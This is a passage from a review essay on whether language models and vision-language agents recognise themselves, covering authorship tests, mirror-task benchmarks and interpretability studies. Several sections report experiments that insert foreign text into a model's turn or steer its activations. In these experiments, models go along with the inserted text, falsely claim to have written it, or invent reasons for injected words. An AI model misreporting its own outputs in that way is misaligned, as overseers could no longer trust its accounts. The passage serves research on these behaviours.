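| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |

Qwen is far better than GPT-4.1 at recognising authorship with two texts, but clearly worse with one. This looks like a double dissociation, because the models should come in the same order in both columns if authorship recognition were a single ability and two texts were just easier than one.

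However, Qwen's different results on single texts and pairs need not mean that it has two separate ways of recognising itself. To judge a single text correctly, a model also needs a sensible threshold for claiming it. St. Amand and colleagues average the share of its own texts that a model claims and the share of other texts that it rejects. A model that claimed all of its own texts and 97 percent of the others would score only 51.5 percent, even though every text it rejected was by someone else. Qwen may therefore recognise its own writing quite well but give nearly the same answer whenever it is shown one text at a time. Showing it a pair removes this problem, because it has to choose one of them.

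The remaining accuracy may still be partly due to quality. An Elo rating averages over many kinds of task, so two models with the same rating may not write equally good code. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for the length of the texts or for whether the answers were correct. An earlier study they cite found that Llama 3 8B became worse at recognising its own text when the texts were the same length. If a model wrote longer answers than other models and tended to pick the longer answer as its own, it would seem to recognise its own text.

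Some cues are less of a problem. GPT-OSS 120B refuses to answer most of the safety questions, and it did much better on these when it saw one text than when it saw two. If it takes a refusal to be its own because it knows that it refuses such questions, it is using knowledge of its own habits, just as a chimpanzee uses knowledge of its own face. A model that claims every long text as its own is only applying a rule that happens to work, unless it has learned that its own answers are long. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is using knowledge of itself or only such a rule.

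In St. Amand and colleagues' full set of pairs, stronger models were much better than weaker ones at recognising their own texts, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.80. Among models within 20 Elo points of each other, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. The sample is small and includes many pairs from the same company, but the drop suggests that stronger models do well mainly because their texts are better. If a new model scored higher on a test against older ones, that would therefore be weak evidence that self-recognition had improved. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and comparable results for models released since mid-2026 do not seem to exist yet.

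### Training a model to claim text

Experimenters can also train a model to recognise its own text, much as Epstein and Chang trained animals to pass the mark test. St. Amand and colleagues trained three smaller models this way, using 100 examples per subject and setting aside a fifth of them to check progress. They then tested the models on formats and subjects not used in training.

Training often improved recognition in formats and subjects the models had not practised, but unevenly. After practising on general conversation in one format, Qwen 3.0 30B improved by an average of 13 to 56 percentage points in the other formats. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 4 to 13 points, while changes for GPT-OSS 20B ranged from −5 to +7. Results varied even more across new subjects: Llama gained 54 points on safety questions and nothing on code, whereas Qwen gained 33 points on code and lost 28 on safety questions.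 A general ability to recognise oneself should not get worse in one subject because of practice in another. The models may have learned particular features of their own style that help in some subjects and mislead in others.

After training, the models also chose their own text more often when asked which of two texts was better, typically by about 25 percentage points. So untrained models seem to claim the texts they prefer, but a model that has learned to claim a text can also come to prefer it. Long and Teplica report that Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar link in their trained models, which favoured their own text more the better they recognised it.

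St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to label text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own, and trained Qwen to do the same with text by GPT-OSS 120B. This training also carried over to new formats and subjects. In a separate test, the models ranked many models' answers to 805 instructions. GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher after the most effective ordinary training, and ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher after being trained to label Qwen's text as its own.

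The training therefore taught the model to attach the word "mine" to a certain style, which did not have to be its own. In Boyle's terms, a model trained on someone else's text makes a mistake in self-identification, if it identifies itself at all. A model trained on its own text makes the right claim, but perhaps for no better reason, since it too has learned which style calls for the answer "yes". High accuracy after training is therefore not evidence that a model knows anything about itself. The results for models without this training are harder to dismiss in this way, though a company's ordinary training might also teach a model which style to call its own, for example if the data include text that its predecessors wrote and labelled with their names.

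### Grouping texts and saying which author is oneself

*AwarenessBench* uses two sub-tasks to test separately whether a model can tell texts apart and whether it can identify its own. In "groups", the model matches new texts to the two writers of a labelled pair. In "who", it says which of those writers is itself. To make each pair, the model continues the first 128 characters of a text that a person wrote, and its continuation appears beside the person's. The design comes from Laine and colleagues.

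Success at "groups" is close to simple self-recognition, because the model only has to respond differently to its own text and the person's. "Who" also requires self-identification, so it is closer to full self-recognition, although the model does not then use its answer for anything.

A model that only compares styles can do well at "groups" and badly at "who", but the reverse is much less likely. If a model can identify its own text in the labelled pair, it can presumably also identify its own text in the new pair, and so match the two. Suppose that it does this correctly with probability *p* each time, and that its mistakes are independent. It then matches the texts correctly when it is right both times or wrong both times:

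P(correct grouping) = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A model that scored 80 percent on "who" (*p* = 0.8) should therefore score at least 68 percent on "groups", even if it never compared the styles of the two pairs directly. A higher "groups" score would suggest that it also compared styles. Because success at "who" brings some success at "groups", the two sub-tasks can produce a single dissociation between simple and full self-recognition but are unlikely to produce a double one.

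A "who" score well below 50 percent would be as informative as a high one, because it would mean that the model could tell the two authors apart but consistently identified itself as the person, perhaps because it rated the person's writing higher.

*AwarenessBench* combines the two sub-tasks in one self-recognition score, so the score doesn't show how well a model did on each. A model that always grouped the texts correctly but guessed which group was its own would score 75, and so would a model that was right three times out of four on both. Guessing on both would score 50. Of the 18 models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 on all 15 abilities in the benchmark. It therefore did better than chance at self-recognition, but good grouping alone could explain that.

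All three people who took the self-recognition test in a pilot scored 100 percent, so the researchers left it out of the main study of 36 people and gave every group a score of 100 on it. They report that even the lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model on self-awareness by about 51 percent. But the human self-awareness score covers only two abilities, self-recognition and knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and the self-recognition score is the assumed 100. People's advantage may well be real, but its size depends heavily on the results of the three pilot participants.

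The "who" sub-task also has the same weakness as Laine's original pairs. The other author is always a person, so a model can answer correctly by reasoning that it is an AI and that one of the texts sounds AI-written. This involves self-identification, because the model has to apply a fact about itself, but it only has to identify itself as an AI, not as a particular model. Replacing the person with another model of similar quality would make the sub-task much harder.

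### Text versions of the mark test

In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues adapted the mark test to stories. One model writes a story, another model (or sometimes the same one) changes part of it, and the first model has to say which part changed. Across six models and about 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently better than chance, but it varied widely depending on which model wrote the story and which one edited it.

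Unlike claiming whole texts, this test does not require the model to say whether it is the author, so it does not matter how willing the model is to claim a text or whether it knows its own name. But the model may also be able to pass without recognising itself. A careful reader can often tell that a sentence has been added to a stranger's story, because the tone changes or a character knows something they shouldn't. Zhu and colleagues found that changes near the beginning or end of a story were the hardest to find. This would make sense if models look for sentences that clash with their surroundings, because a sentence in the middle has text on both sides.

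Freiburger and colleagues dealt with the same problem in garter snakes by also adding olive oil to another snake's scent. The equivalent would be to ask each model to find changes in other models' stories. If it found them just as easily, its success with its own stories would show only that it can detect inconsistencies. If it did better with its own stories, it would have to be using some knowledge of how it writes, although it might still not identify the story as its own.

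St. Amand and colleagues used a format that also resembles a mark test. They put a single text in the model's own turn, told the model there was a 50 percent chance that someone had replaced its last answer, and asked whether the answer was still its own. Against equally strong writers, all 12 models scored within five percentage points of chance. The models that Asvin G. and Lindsey tested, by contrast, could report that someone else's words had been placed in their turn. The results may differ partly because St. Amand and colleagues' replacements were sensible answers to the same question by equally good models, which are very hard to notice.

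Unlike these tests, one text game lets a model act and see what happens, as chimpanzees and wrasse do when they move in front of a mirror before passing the mirror test. In each round, the model writes a single word and then sees two words, one from "Source 1" and one from "Source 2". One source always repeats the word the model has just written, and the other gives words from elsewhere. The model has up to 20 rounds to say which source is itself.

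An animal with a memory could easily do this by waving an arm and seeing which figure waves too. But the model keeps no record of which word it chose, and sees only the two words side by side. To detect the link between its choices and what it sees, it needs a plan that works without memory. It could write a word so strange that no other source would produce it, and in the next round conclude that the strange word must be its own.

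Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning turned on, almost always won when the other words came from a fixed list. It wrote ornate words such as "Kaleidoscope" and "Luminescence", then picked the source whose words sounded most like something it would write, so it was using knowledge of its own style rather than contingency detection. When the other source copied its words one to three rounds later and then continued in a similar style, style no longer helped, and the model did no better than chance. It occasionally tried a bizarre word, but too rarely to tell whether this helped.

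GPT-5.4, by contrast, used strange strings such as "zxqv9" in more than 70 percent of its games, and its reasoning suggests that it did so to recognise them later. When the strings appeared in the next round, it failed to conclude that they were its own, and it won no more often in games with them than in games without them. In one game, it wrote "sesquipedalian", "defenestration" and "zymoglyph", and then reasoned that the other source was probably itself because long, rare words seemed a bit showy.

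## What measurements inside language models add

A model may recognise its own text because it knows how it writes, or because it uses a rule that happens to work. To find out which, researchers can look inside the model for what its answer depends on, change that, and check whether the answer changes.

A language model represents each token it reads as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a difference between two kinds of text often corresponds to a direction in that space. To find a direction for cheerfulness, for example, researchers could subtract the average activations for gloomy sentences from the average for cheerful ones. The direction affects the model's behaviour if adding it to the activations makes the model write more cheerfully.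 If removing it makes the model less cheerful, the model was relying on it.

The model's final activations determine the probability of each possible next token, and therefore the entropy of that distribution. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris", so the entropy is close to zero. If the probability were split equally between two tokens, the entropy would be 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

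Outside researchers can make these measurements only on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and most of those tested are much less capable than the best current models. Much of the work is in recent preprints, and no independent team seems to have replicated the main results yet.

### A direction for claiming authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for a direction related to authorship in a small chat model. The model could tell its own text from human text, though not very reliably. It mostly could not tell its own text from other AI models' text of the same length. The base model, before the post-training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, did no better than chance on single texts.

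The researchers took 290 pairs of texts in which the chat model had correctly judged both its own text and a person's, and averaged the difference in activations between the two. Adding the resulting direction in the middle layers made the model claim it had written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. With the direction added, the model responded to a newspaper report about election lawsuits with "I think that I wrote this!" Removing the direction reduced its claims of authorship from about 50 percent to under 30 percent, without affecting its answers on unrelated tasks. When the researchers added the direction only to the tokens of one text in a pair, the model tended to pick that text as its own.

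So the model's claims depend partly on this direction, but the direction may represent "what a chat assistant would write" rather than "what I would write". The texts most aligned with it were cheery and conversational, and those most opposed to it were unpleasant or technical. The researchers also built it by contrasting the model's text with text written by people, so the result shows at most that the model identifies itself as an AI assistant.

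The base model's early layers also responded differently to text by the model and text by people. This difference affected the answer about authorship only in the chat model. The base model therefore has something like simple self-recognition but can't use it to say which text is its own.

*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) measured how much information about authorship a model's activations contain. Four small models summarised BBC news articles in one or two sentences. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell each model's summaries from the BBC's own, using only the model's average activations as it read them. They compared the classifier with perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text on average. Both were scored by the chance of ranking a random summary by the model above a random one by a person, so guessing would give 50 percent.

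When Llama 3.1 8B could see the article, the classifier scored 99.99 percent and perplexity scored 99.19 percent. Without the article, the classifier still scored 99.16 percent but perplexity scored only 47.86 percent, presumably because the names and numbers in a summary are hard to predict without it.

However, the classifier recognises the text here, and researchers trained it from outside the model. Its success does not show that the model itself can recognise the text, just as a blood test can reveal anaemia that the patient does not know about. When Ackerman and Panickssery gave their model a very similar task, with single-sentence BBC summaries, the model's answers ranked its own text above a person's only 61 percent of the time. The models and procedures were not identical, but the gap between the results is so large that the model probably had much more information about authorship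 than it used.

Ardoin and colleagues also gave copies of the same model artificial signatures. They added a different random direction to each copy's activations as it wrote, then had an unaltered copy read the text. A second classifier used the reader's activations to identify which of two copies had written a text, and was right about 99 percent of the time. Detection fell to chance when a model with a different architecture had written the text. The method is useful for tracing a text to its source, but it reveals little about self-recognition, because the researchers chose the signatures and detected them only with their classifier.

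### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower when models process text they are producing themselves than when they process other text. This difference overstates the effect of authorship, because entropy is also lower for any text in the assistant's turn of a conversation, whoever wrote it. When the researchers kept the prompts and formatting the same, entropy in models with about 70 billion parameters was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own answers than on other models' answers.

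The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, although the researchers tested only two or three models of each size. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show the effect when it read the chat version's answers, but it had not written those answers. OLMo-3 allows a fairer comparison because its developers released versions from several stages of training, and each version could read its own text.

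| Version of OLMo-3 32B | What the latest stage of training does | Entropy on its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Teaches it to predict text | About the same as on other models' text |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Has it imitate example answers | Lower, but only in the assistant's turn |
| After preference training | Teaches it to favour the better of two answers | Lower in every format |
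| After reinforcement learning | Rewards answers that a program can check | Lower by a wider margin |

The effect appeared surprisingly early, given that fine-tuning and preference training can both use text that the model did not write. Ackerman and Panickssery had concluded that a model must have been exposed to its own text to recognise it, but the entropy effect may not require this exposure.

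Part of the explanation seems to be surprise. If a model gave a token probability *p*, the token's surprise is *S* = −log *p*. On average, the surprise of the tokens a model chooses for itself equals the entropy *H* it had just before choosing them. Another model's text contains more tokens that it would not have chosen. Asvin G. and Lindsey appended various tokens to a fixed text and found that entropy changed roughly according to

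Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

where *a* is the model's sensitivity to unexpected tokens. A token more surprising than expected therefore makes the model less certain of what comes next. Entropy also rose when the researchers changed the activations in the direction that represents surprise. The sensitivity *a* was about the same in the base and chat models, but *β* was strongly negative when the chat model used its conversation format. In that format, entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

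On this account, the model does not need to classify text as its own. Its predictions become more certain because the text keeps matching them. This is simple self-recognition at most, and memorised passages by other authors also produce low entropy.

Some results suggest there is more to the effect. When the researchers instructed all the models to write as pirates, each still had lower entropy on its own text than on the others', so it was responding to more than the usual assistant style. Llama 3.1 70B also represented entropy and surprise along almost unrelated directions depending on whether the assistant's turns in a conversation were its own. But the replacement turns came from a model with only 3 billion parameters, so the difference might reflect the quality of the writing. Using turns from an equally capable model would help to rule this out.

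### Reporting that someone has inserted text

Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked whether models use the entropy effect when they report that someone has tampered with their answers. They told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50 percent chance researchers had written the start of its answer, and asked it after it answered whether they had. For example, a question might ask it to think of a food, while the inserted text began "Haggis is". The researchers had taken these openings from the model's own answers to questions about haggis and other specific topics, so their style was unlikely to reveal the tampering.

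While it writes, the model can use the activations it stored when it read the question. The researchers replaced these with the activations for a question that specifically asked about haggis. Across five topics, the probability that the model reported an insertion then fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had chosen its topic freely, the same replacement could make it report an insertion that had never happened. This worked for all eight topics tested, although the replacement had to come at a different point for some.

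The model therefore seems to compare what it wrote with what it was going to write about. The replacement changed the model's report even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, when it could no longer affect that answer's entropy. The researchers also split the replacement's effect into two parts. The part in the directions for entropy and surprise did not change the report, and the rest reproduced the full effect. This is good evidence that the report does not depend on the mechanism behind the entropy effect. To complete a double dissociation, the researchers would also have to change the model's entropy through surprise and find that its report stayed the same.

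The model's own explanations would not have revealed this. After one insertion, it wrote that its first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic than my usual tone".

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) had already found something similar in Claude models. He asked a model to say the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually apologised and called it an accident. He then repeated the test, but added a direction for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence. This time the model often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

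Adding the direction for a different word did not have the same effect, nor did adding the direction for "bread" only after the answer. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the added direction had not replaced what the model read. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

People can make the same kind of judgement. If a phone changes a word in someone's message, that person knows they didn't mean to write the new word, even if they often use it. They are comparing the message with what they intended to write, which is more like contingency detection than like knowing one's appearance. A model that can make this comparison may still be unable to pick out its own text in a new conversation, where it has no stored intention to compare with the text.

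Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations, so it is uncertain how widely Lindsey's results apply. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes an attempt to repeat a different experiment of his, in which models had to notice and name a concept he had added to their activations. Opus 4 and 4.1 had succeeded about 20 percent of the time, but Llama succeeded in none of 400 trials. The attempt used only two concepts and a compressed version of Llama, and it did not test whether Llama checks its intentions.

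Models can also recognise inserted text without acting on it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which a model had a consistent preference, such as whether it liked indie or blockbuster games. The researchers then inserted text that argued for the other side. When the inserted text opened the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign but went along with it in 28 percent of cases. In 12 percent, it returned to its own preference but said it had written the text. When the inserted text was a complete earlier answer, the model identified it but went along with it in 4 percent of cases, and returned to its own preference but claimed the text in 28 percent.

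Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models identified the text as foreign, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they changed course. Llama could report insertions in its own style, so models probably have more than one way to detect that a text is not theirs. They can also rely on incidental formatting. In another test by Wang and colleagues, the software had added hidden tags to some messages, and removing the tags substantially changed how often models claimed to have written the messages.

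### Self-index and self-reference

In a conversation, special markers label each message as the user's or the model's. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how models use this information. It defines a *self-index* as a difference in a model's activations that marks a message as belonging to the model's own role in the conversation, and compares this to the way most animals tag signals they produce themselves. *Self-reference* is the ability to recognise one's own earlier messages.

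The researchers prepared 150 short, neutral texts and presented each to 25 open-weight models in three ways: as the model's own message, as a user's message, and as a system message, which normally contains a developer's instructions. They measured the distance *D* between the activations for each pair of versions and calculated

*R* = *D*(user, system) / average of *D*(own, user) and *D*(own, system)

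A low *R* means that the user and system versions are close together and the model's own version is far from both. The researchers calculated the same ratio for the other two roles. A layer carries the index if the ratio for the model's own role is the lowest of the three in at least 80 percent of the texts set aside for testing. A model has the index if any layer after the first third carries it.

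By this criterion, 13 of the 25 models had a self-index. Seven of these also had self-reference, meaning that they claimed authorship of messages in their own turn at least 10 percentage points more often than of other messages. No model had self-reference without a self-index, which would happen 0.4 percent of the time if the two were unrelated.

Some such relationship is inevitable, because the three versions contain the same text and a model can answer differently about them only if its activations differ. It is less obvious that the model's own version should stand apart from both of the others, so the result is still informative. The threshold for self-reference is also low. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed even though, in one set of trials, it claimed only 24 percent of the messages in its own turn. Gemma-4-31B had neither ability when the message opened the conversation, but had both when the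 message followed a request from the user.

Li and colleagues then edited the index in six models, using eight directions in each layer. To remove it, they replaced the activations of a message in the model's own turn, along those directions, with the activations from the same message in the user's turn. To install it, they did the reverse. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edits had not damaged them in general.

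They also devised a game in which the model is never asked who wrote anything. One player thinks of a number and the other guesses it. A message states that whoever wrote it has the secret number. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the message is in its own turn and guess if it is in the user's turn. The table shows results for four models with one version of the game's instructions.

| Model | Claims its own message, before and after removal | Claims the user's message, before and after installation | Change in acting as the secret-keeper after removal | Change in acting as the secret-keeper after installation |
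|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% → 3% | 0% → 51% | −100 points | +20 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 80% → 4% | 4% → 53% | None | +25 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% → 1% | 0% → 46% | −36 points | +72 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% → 0% | 0% → 3% | None | +66 points |

Removing the index almost eliminated claims of authorship in all six models. Installing it produced such claims in all six, but very few in GLM. In the game, 13 of the 18 edits changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction, and the other five had no effect.

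Li and colleagues conclude that a model's claim to have written a message and its move in the game both depend on the same index, but the edits did not always change both. After removal, Qwen denied writing the message but still played as if it had written it. After installation, GLM rarely claimed the user's message but often played as if it were its own. One possible reason is that the edits leave the marker naming the speaker untouched, so a model might still use it directly.

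The index also depends on formatting in at least one model. Qwen's standard format adds an empty reasoning block to its own earlier messages. When the block was removed and reasoning was off, Qwen carried the index in only nine of 64 layers, all early ones, and its claims fell from 79 to 10 percent. Two other models had an index without this extra formatting, so the formatting can't always be the cause.

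### Two components or two questions?

Li and colleagues wrote the 150 texts themselves, so whenever a model claimed to have written one, the claim was literally false. Their probe tests whether the model uses the role the conversation assigns to a text, whereas tests of authorship recognition mostly measure whether a model can tell if a text sounds like its own.

A child at nursery can find her coat by the name sewn into it or by recognising the coat. The two methods normally lead her to the same coat, but they won't if someone has sewn her name into another child's. Text in a conversation can produce the same conflict between label and recognition.

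| | In the model's turn | In the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model wrote | Role and style both suggest "mine" | Style suggests "mine", role suggests "the user's" |
| Text someone else wrote | Role suggests "mine", style suggests "not mine" | Neither suggests "mine" |

Li and colleagues tested only the bottom row, and scored a model as correct when it claimed the text on the left. In St. Amand and colleagues' test for replaced answers, the same claim would be an error. For now, assigned role and authorship are therefore better treated as separate questions than as components of one ability.

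Still, the answers to the two questions may affect each other. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy in all four situations and found that it was lower for the model's own text and lower in the model's own turn. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-3 had lower entropy on its own text only in its own turn, so the two effects can be linked at one stage of training and separate later. But entropy does not show whom the model takes to be the author.

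A more direct experiment would ask the model who wrote each text in all four situations, then remove the index and ask again. It should also use pairs of texts that both appear in the user's turn, so that the model cannot use role to identify its own. If the model could still pick out its own text from these pairs after the index was removed, authorship recognition would not depend on the index. If it no longer could, the model would be using the index to answer both questions, which would be a good reason to call the index a component of self-recognition.

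## Mirror tasks for vision-language agents

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text. If it also controls a simulated body, researchers can put that body in front of a mirror, which is not possible in text-based tests such as *A Mirror Test for LLMs*. Unlike the Nao robot, these models were not designed to find marks on their faces, so any success has to come from their general training. Ziliotto and colleagues test whether an agent can learn its own colour from a mirror, and *MirrorBench* tests whether it can touch a mark on its own body.

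### Learning one's own colour

In the basic task, the agent starts in a room with a mirror and three coloured cubes, one of which matches its body. It sees the room from a first-person view that never includes its body, except in the mirror. A successful episode goes like this:

1. The model receives the current view, its position, a short note about its last step and the number of steps left. The instructions tell it to identify its own body colour "using mirror evidence" and then select the matching cube.
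2. It replies with a description of the view, its reasoning, the colour it takes itself to be, and an action. It can move forwards or backwards, turn 30 degrees, or finish.
3. The simulator carries out the action and sends a new view. The old image is gone, and only written notes carry over.
4. After some exploring, the mirror comes into view with a robot in it, and the model notes the robot's colour.
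5. The agent walks to within one step of the cube of that colour and finishes. If it has not finished after 100 steps, it fails.

Eight models each played 21 episodes in each of five conditions. The table shows how many they got right. In the first four conditions, an agent that always picked a cube at random would average seven correct.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement about its colour | Other robots present | Reflection partly covered |
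|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Gemma4 26B | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemma4 31B | 12 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

### What the controls rule out

Removing the mirror tests whether agents can succeed by guessing or by using another clue in the room. Without it, they chose a cube in just under 100 of 168 episodes, and about a third of those choices were correct, as expected from guessing. Claude's 11 correct choices are a high score but could be chance, since an agent that guessed every time would do at least that well about 6 percent of the time, and one such score among eight models is not very surprising. The mirror made the clearest difference to Qwen. It seems to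 have made none to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose correctly nine times with the mirror and eight times without it.

The system message begins with a false statement that the agent is a robot of another colour, to test whether the agent relies on what it sees or what it is told. Claude's correct choices fell from 19 to three, although it had the mirror in view in every episode, while GPT 5.1 did as well as before.

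Claude may have deferred to the system message, or it may have concluded that a blue robot in the mirror could not be itself because it "knew" that it was red. In the second case, it would resemble the toddlers who ignored stickers on their legs after experimenters had dressed them in unfamiliar trousers. The agent's written reasoning might show which happened, though models' explanations of their own behaviour are not always reliable.

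Adding between one and six moving robots rules out the crude rule that any robot in the mirror is oneself. Three models still chose correctly 14 or 15 times. Ziliotto and colleagues intended agents to work out which reflection moved when they did, but a model that sees one image at a time is badly placed to do this. It could instead use the fact that when it faces a mirror squarely, its own reflection is in the middle of the view. So these successes are not good evidence of contingency detection. (Gemini 2.5 Pro did better here than in the simpler room, perhaps because it explored for longer. It took 43 steps on average, compared with 24.)

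In the last condition, clutter and moving robots sometimes cover the reflection, and there is no cube to choose. The agent succeeds if it states its own colour when it finishes. The condition is meant to test whether the agent can still recognise itself from a partial view, and Ziliotto and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that it cannot. However, the agent is told only to "explore the room and observe distractor robots" and is never asked for its own colour. In most failures, the agent named no colour at all. These failures may have occurred because the task was unclear, which may also be why the Kenyan children stood still at the mirror.

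### Right words and wrong actions

Ziliotto and colleagues also recorded whether an agent named its own colour correctly at least once before finishing. After the false statement, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 20 of 21 episodes, but it chose the right cube in only seven, the wrong cube in eight and no cube in six. This behaviour is a little like that of the children in Suddendorf's study who said "me" when they saw themselves on video but did not reach for the sticker.

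Ministral's two correct choices in the basic task also understate what it could apparently learn from its reflection. It named the right colour in 14 episodes with a mirror, compared with two without one, but it finished only three episodes. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view in every episode and failed nine times, six of them because it ran out of steps. Getting to a cube in time is a performance demand, and it accounts for most of these two models' failures.

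Naming the right colour once is a lenient criterion, though. Without a mirror, Claude named a colour for itself in every episode, and at some point named the right one in 16 of them, perhaps by trying several. Agents more rarely act correctly without ever naming the right colour, and this looks like luck. GPT 5.1 did so four times without a mirror.

### Four levels of help

*MirrorBench* is closer to the original mark test. A simulated human or robot body faces a mirror with a mark on it, and the model moves one hand a step at a time in any of six directions until it reaches the mark or runs out of steps. Every level uses the same scene, but the instructions give less help at each successive level.

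| Level | What the instructions reveal | What the agent must now work out | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is a mirror, the mark is on the agent's body, and here is how to reason about it | How to recognise the real hand and find the mark in the mirror | 50% |
| 1 | There is a mirror, and the mark is on the agent's body | Where reflected things really are (mirror correspondence) | 27% |
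| 2 | The mark is on the agent's body | That it is looking at a mirror | 0% |
| 3 | Neither fact | That the marked body is its own (self-identification) | 3% |

Success alone does not show whether a failed agent nearly reached the mark. *MirrorBench* therefore adds the share of steps that brought the hand closer, and two measures of how much of the distance it covered. If *d*₀ is the starting distance, *d*ₜ the final distance and *d*ₛ the distance that counts as success, the final measure is

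completion = 1 − (*d*ₜ − *d*ₛ)/(*d*₀ − *d*ₛ)

An agent that reaches the mark scores 1, and one that ends further away than it started scores below zero. The other measure replaces *d*ₜ with the smallest distance during the episode. The combined score averages all four measures. People always reached the mark and had a combined score of 0.97. An agent that moved at random succeeded 1.5 percent of the time and had a combined score of 0.17.

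The next table gives the success rate and combined score for five of the 18 models.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50%, 0.71 | 9%, 0.47 | 0%, 0.26 | 3%, 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44%, 0.67 | 24%, 0.55 | 0%, −0.18 | 0%, −0.15 |
| GLM-4.5V | 31%, 0.54 | 8%, 0.36 | 0%, −0.22 | 0%, −0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19%, 0.51 | 27%, 0.55 | 0%, −0.09 | 0%, 0.11 |
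| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 9%, 0.33 | 0%, 0.22 | 0%, 0.06 | 0%, 0.01 |

Many of the smaller models did worse than random movement. *MirrorBench* attributes this to agents steering towards the reflected body instead of the real one. If the mirror faces the body squarely, the reflected mark is at the same height as the real one and just as far to the left or right, but lies behind the glass. A hand reaching for the reflection therefore gets closer to the real mark in height and sideways position but further away in depth. This could explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash, on Level 2, covered nearly half the distance to the mark at its closest but ended up almost as far away as it had started, and never succeeded.

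Success disappears on Level 2, where the instructions no longer mention the mirror but the agent still knows that the mark is on its own body. Failures there reveal nothing about self-identification, which is not tested until Level 3. A model that fails on Level 2 because it does not notice the mirror will probably fail on Level 3 for the same reason, whether or not it could have identified itself. Gemini's two successes on Level 3 do not change this, because both were with robot bodies, on which random movement reached the mark about 6 percent of the time.

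The benchmark needs a version that mentions the mirror without revealing whose body the mark is on. If models that succeed on Level 1 failed this version, a lack of self-identification would be a much more plausible explanation.

### How the two benchmarks fit together

Ziliotto and colleagues remove possible sources of information to find out what success depends on, while *MirrorBench* removes help to test how well agents do without it. Each study would benefit from using the other's method as well.

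The instructions in the colour task mention both the mirror and the agent's own body, so they are roughly equivalent to Level 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 might do far worse if the instructions left out the word "mirror", as its predecessor did on *MirrorBench*. This is only a guess, because the models differ and walking to a cube is easier than steering a hand.

*MirrorBench* never tests agents without the mirror. Random movement controls well for luck, but not for a habit of moving the hand towards the head. Heyes raised the same worry about Gallup's chimpanzees.

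### Self-identification or knowledge of mirrors?

Models are trained on a great deal of text about mirrors, probably including descriptions of the mark test. Ziliotto and colleagues acknowledge that agents may rely on such knowledge. An agent could pass the colour task by applying a rule that the robot in the mirror is the one looking into it. Such an agent would behave the same way if the instructions asked for "the colour of the robot in the mirror" and never mentioned its own body.

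An experiment without a mirror shows how much a model can work out about its body from general knowledge. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) connected Gemini 2.0 Flash to the sensors of a real wheeled robot and repeatedly asked it what it was. It first answered "static sensing unit" but soon settled on a mobile robot. Another language model rated its answers at 3.27 out of 5 on average. Without the camera, the rating fell to 1.66, and the model often identified itself as a hovering drone. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say that the model's existing knowledge shapes its self-identification from the start. A model that was told the same data came from another robot might well reach the same conclusion.

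But knowing about mirrors from text is not enough to use one. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Depth Lies*, tested newer models on photographs of rooms and streets with reflective surfaces. The questions were about ordinary objects, so the models did not have to recognise themselves. They even received the outline of each reflective surface and a map of measured distances.

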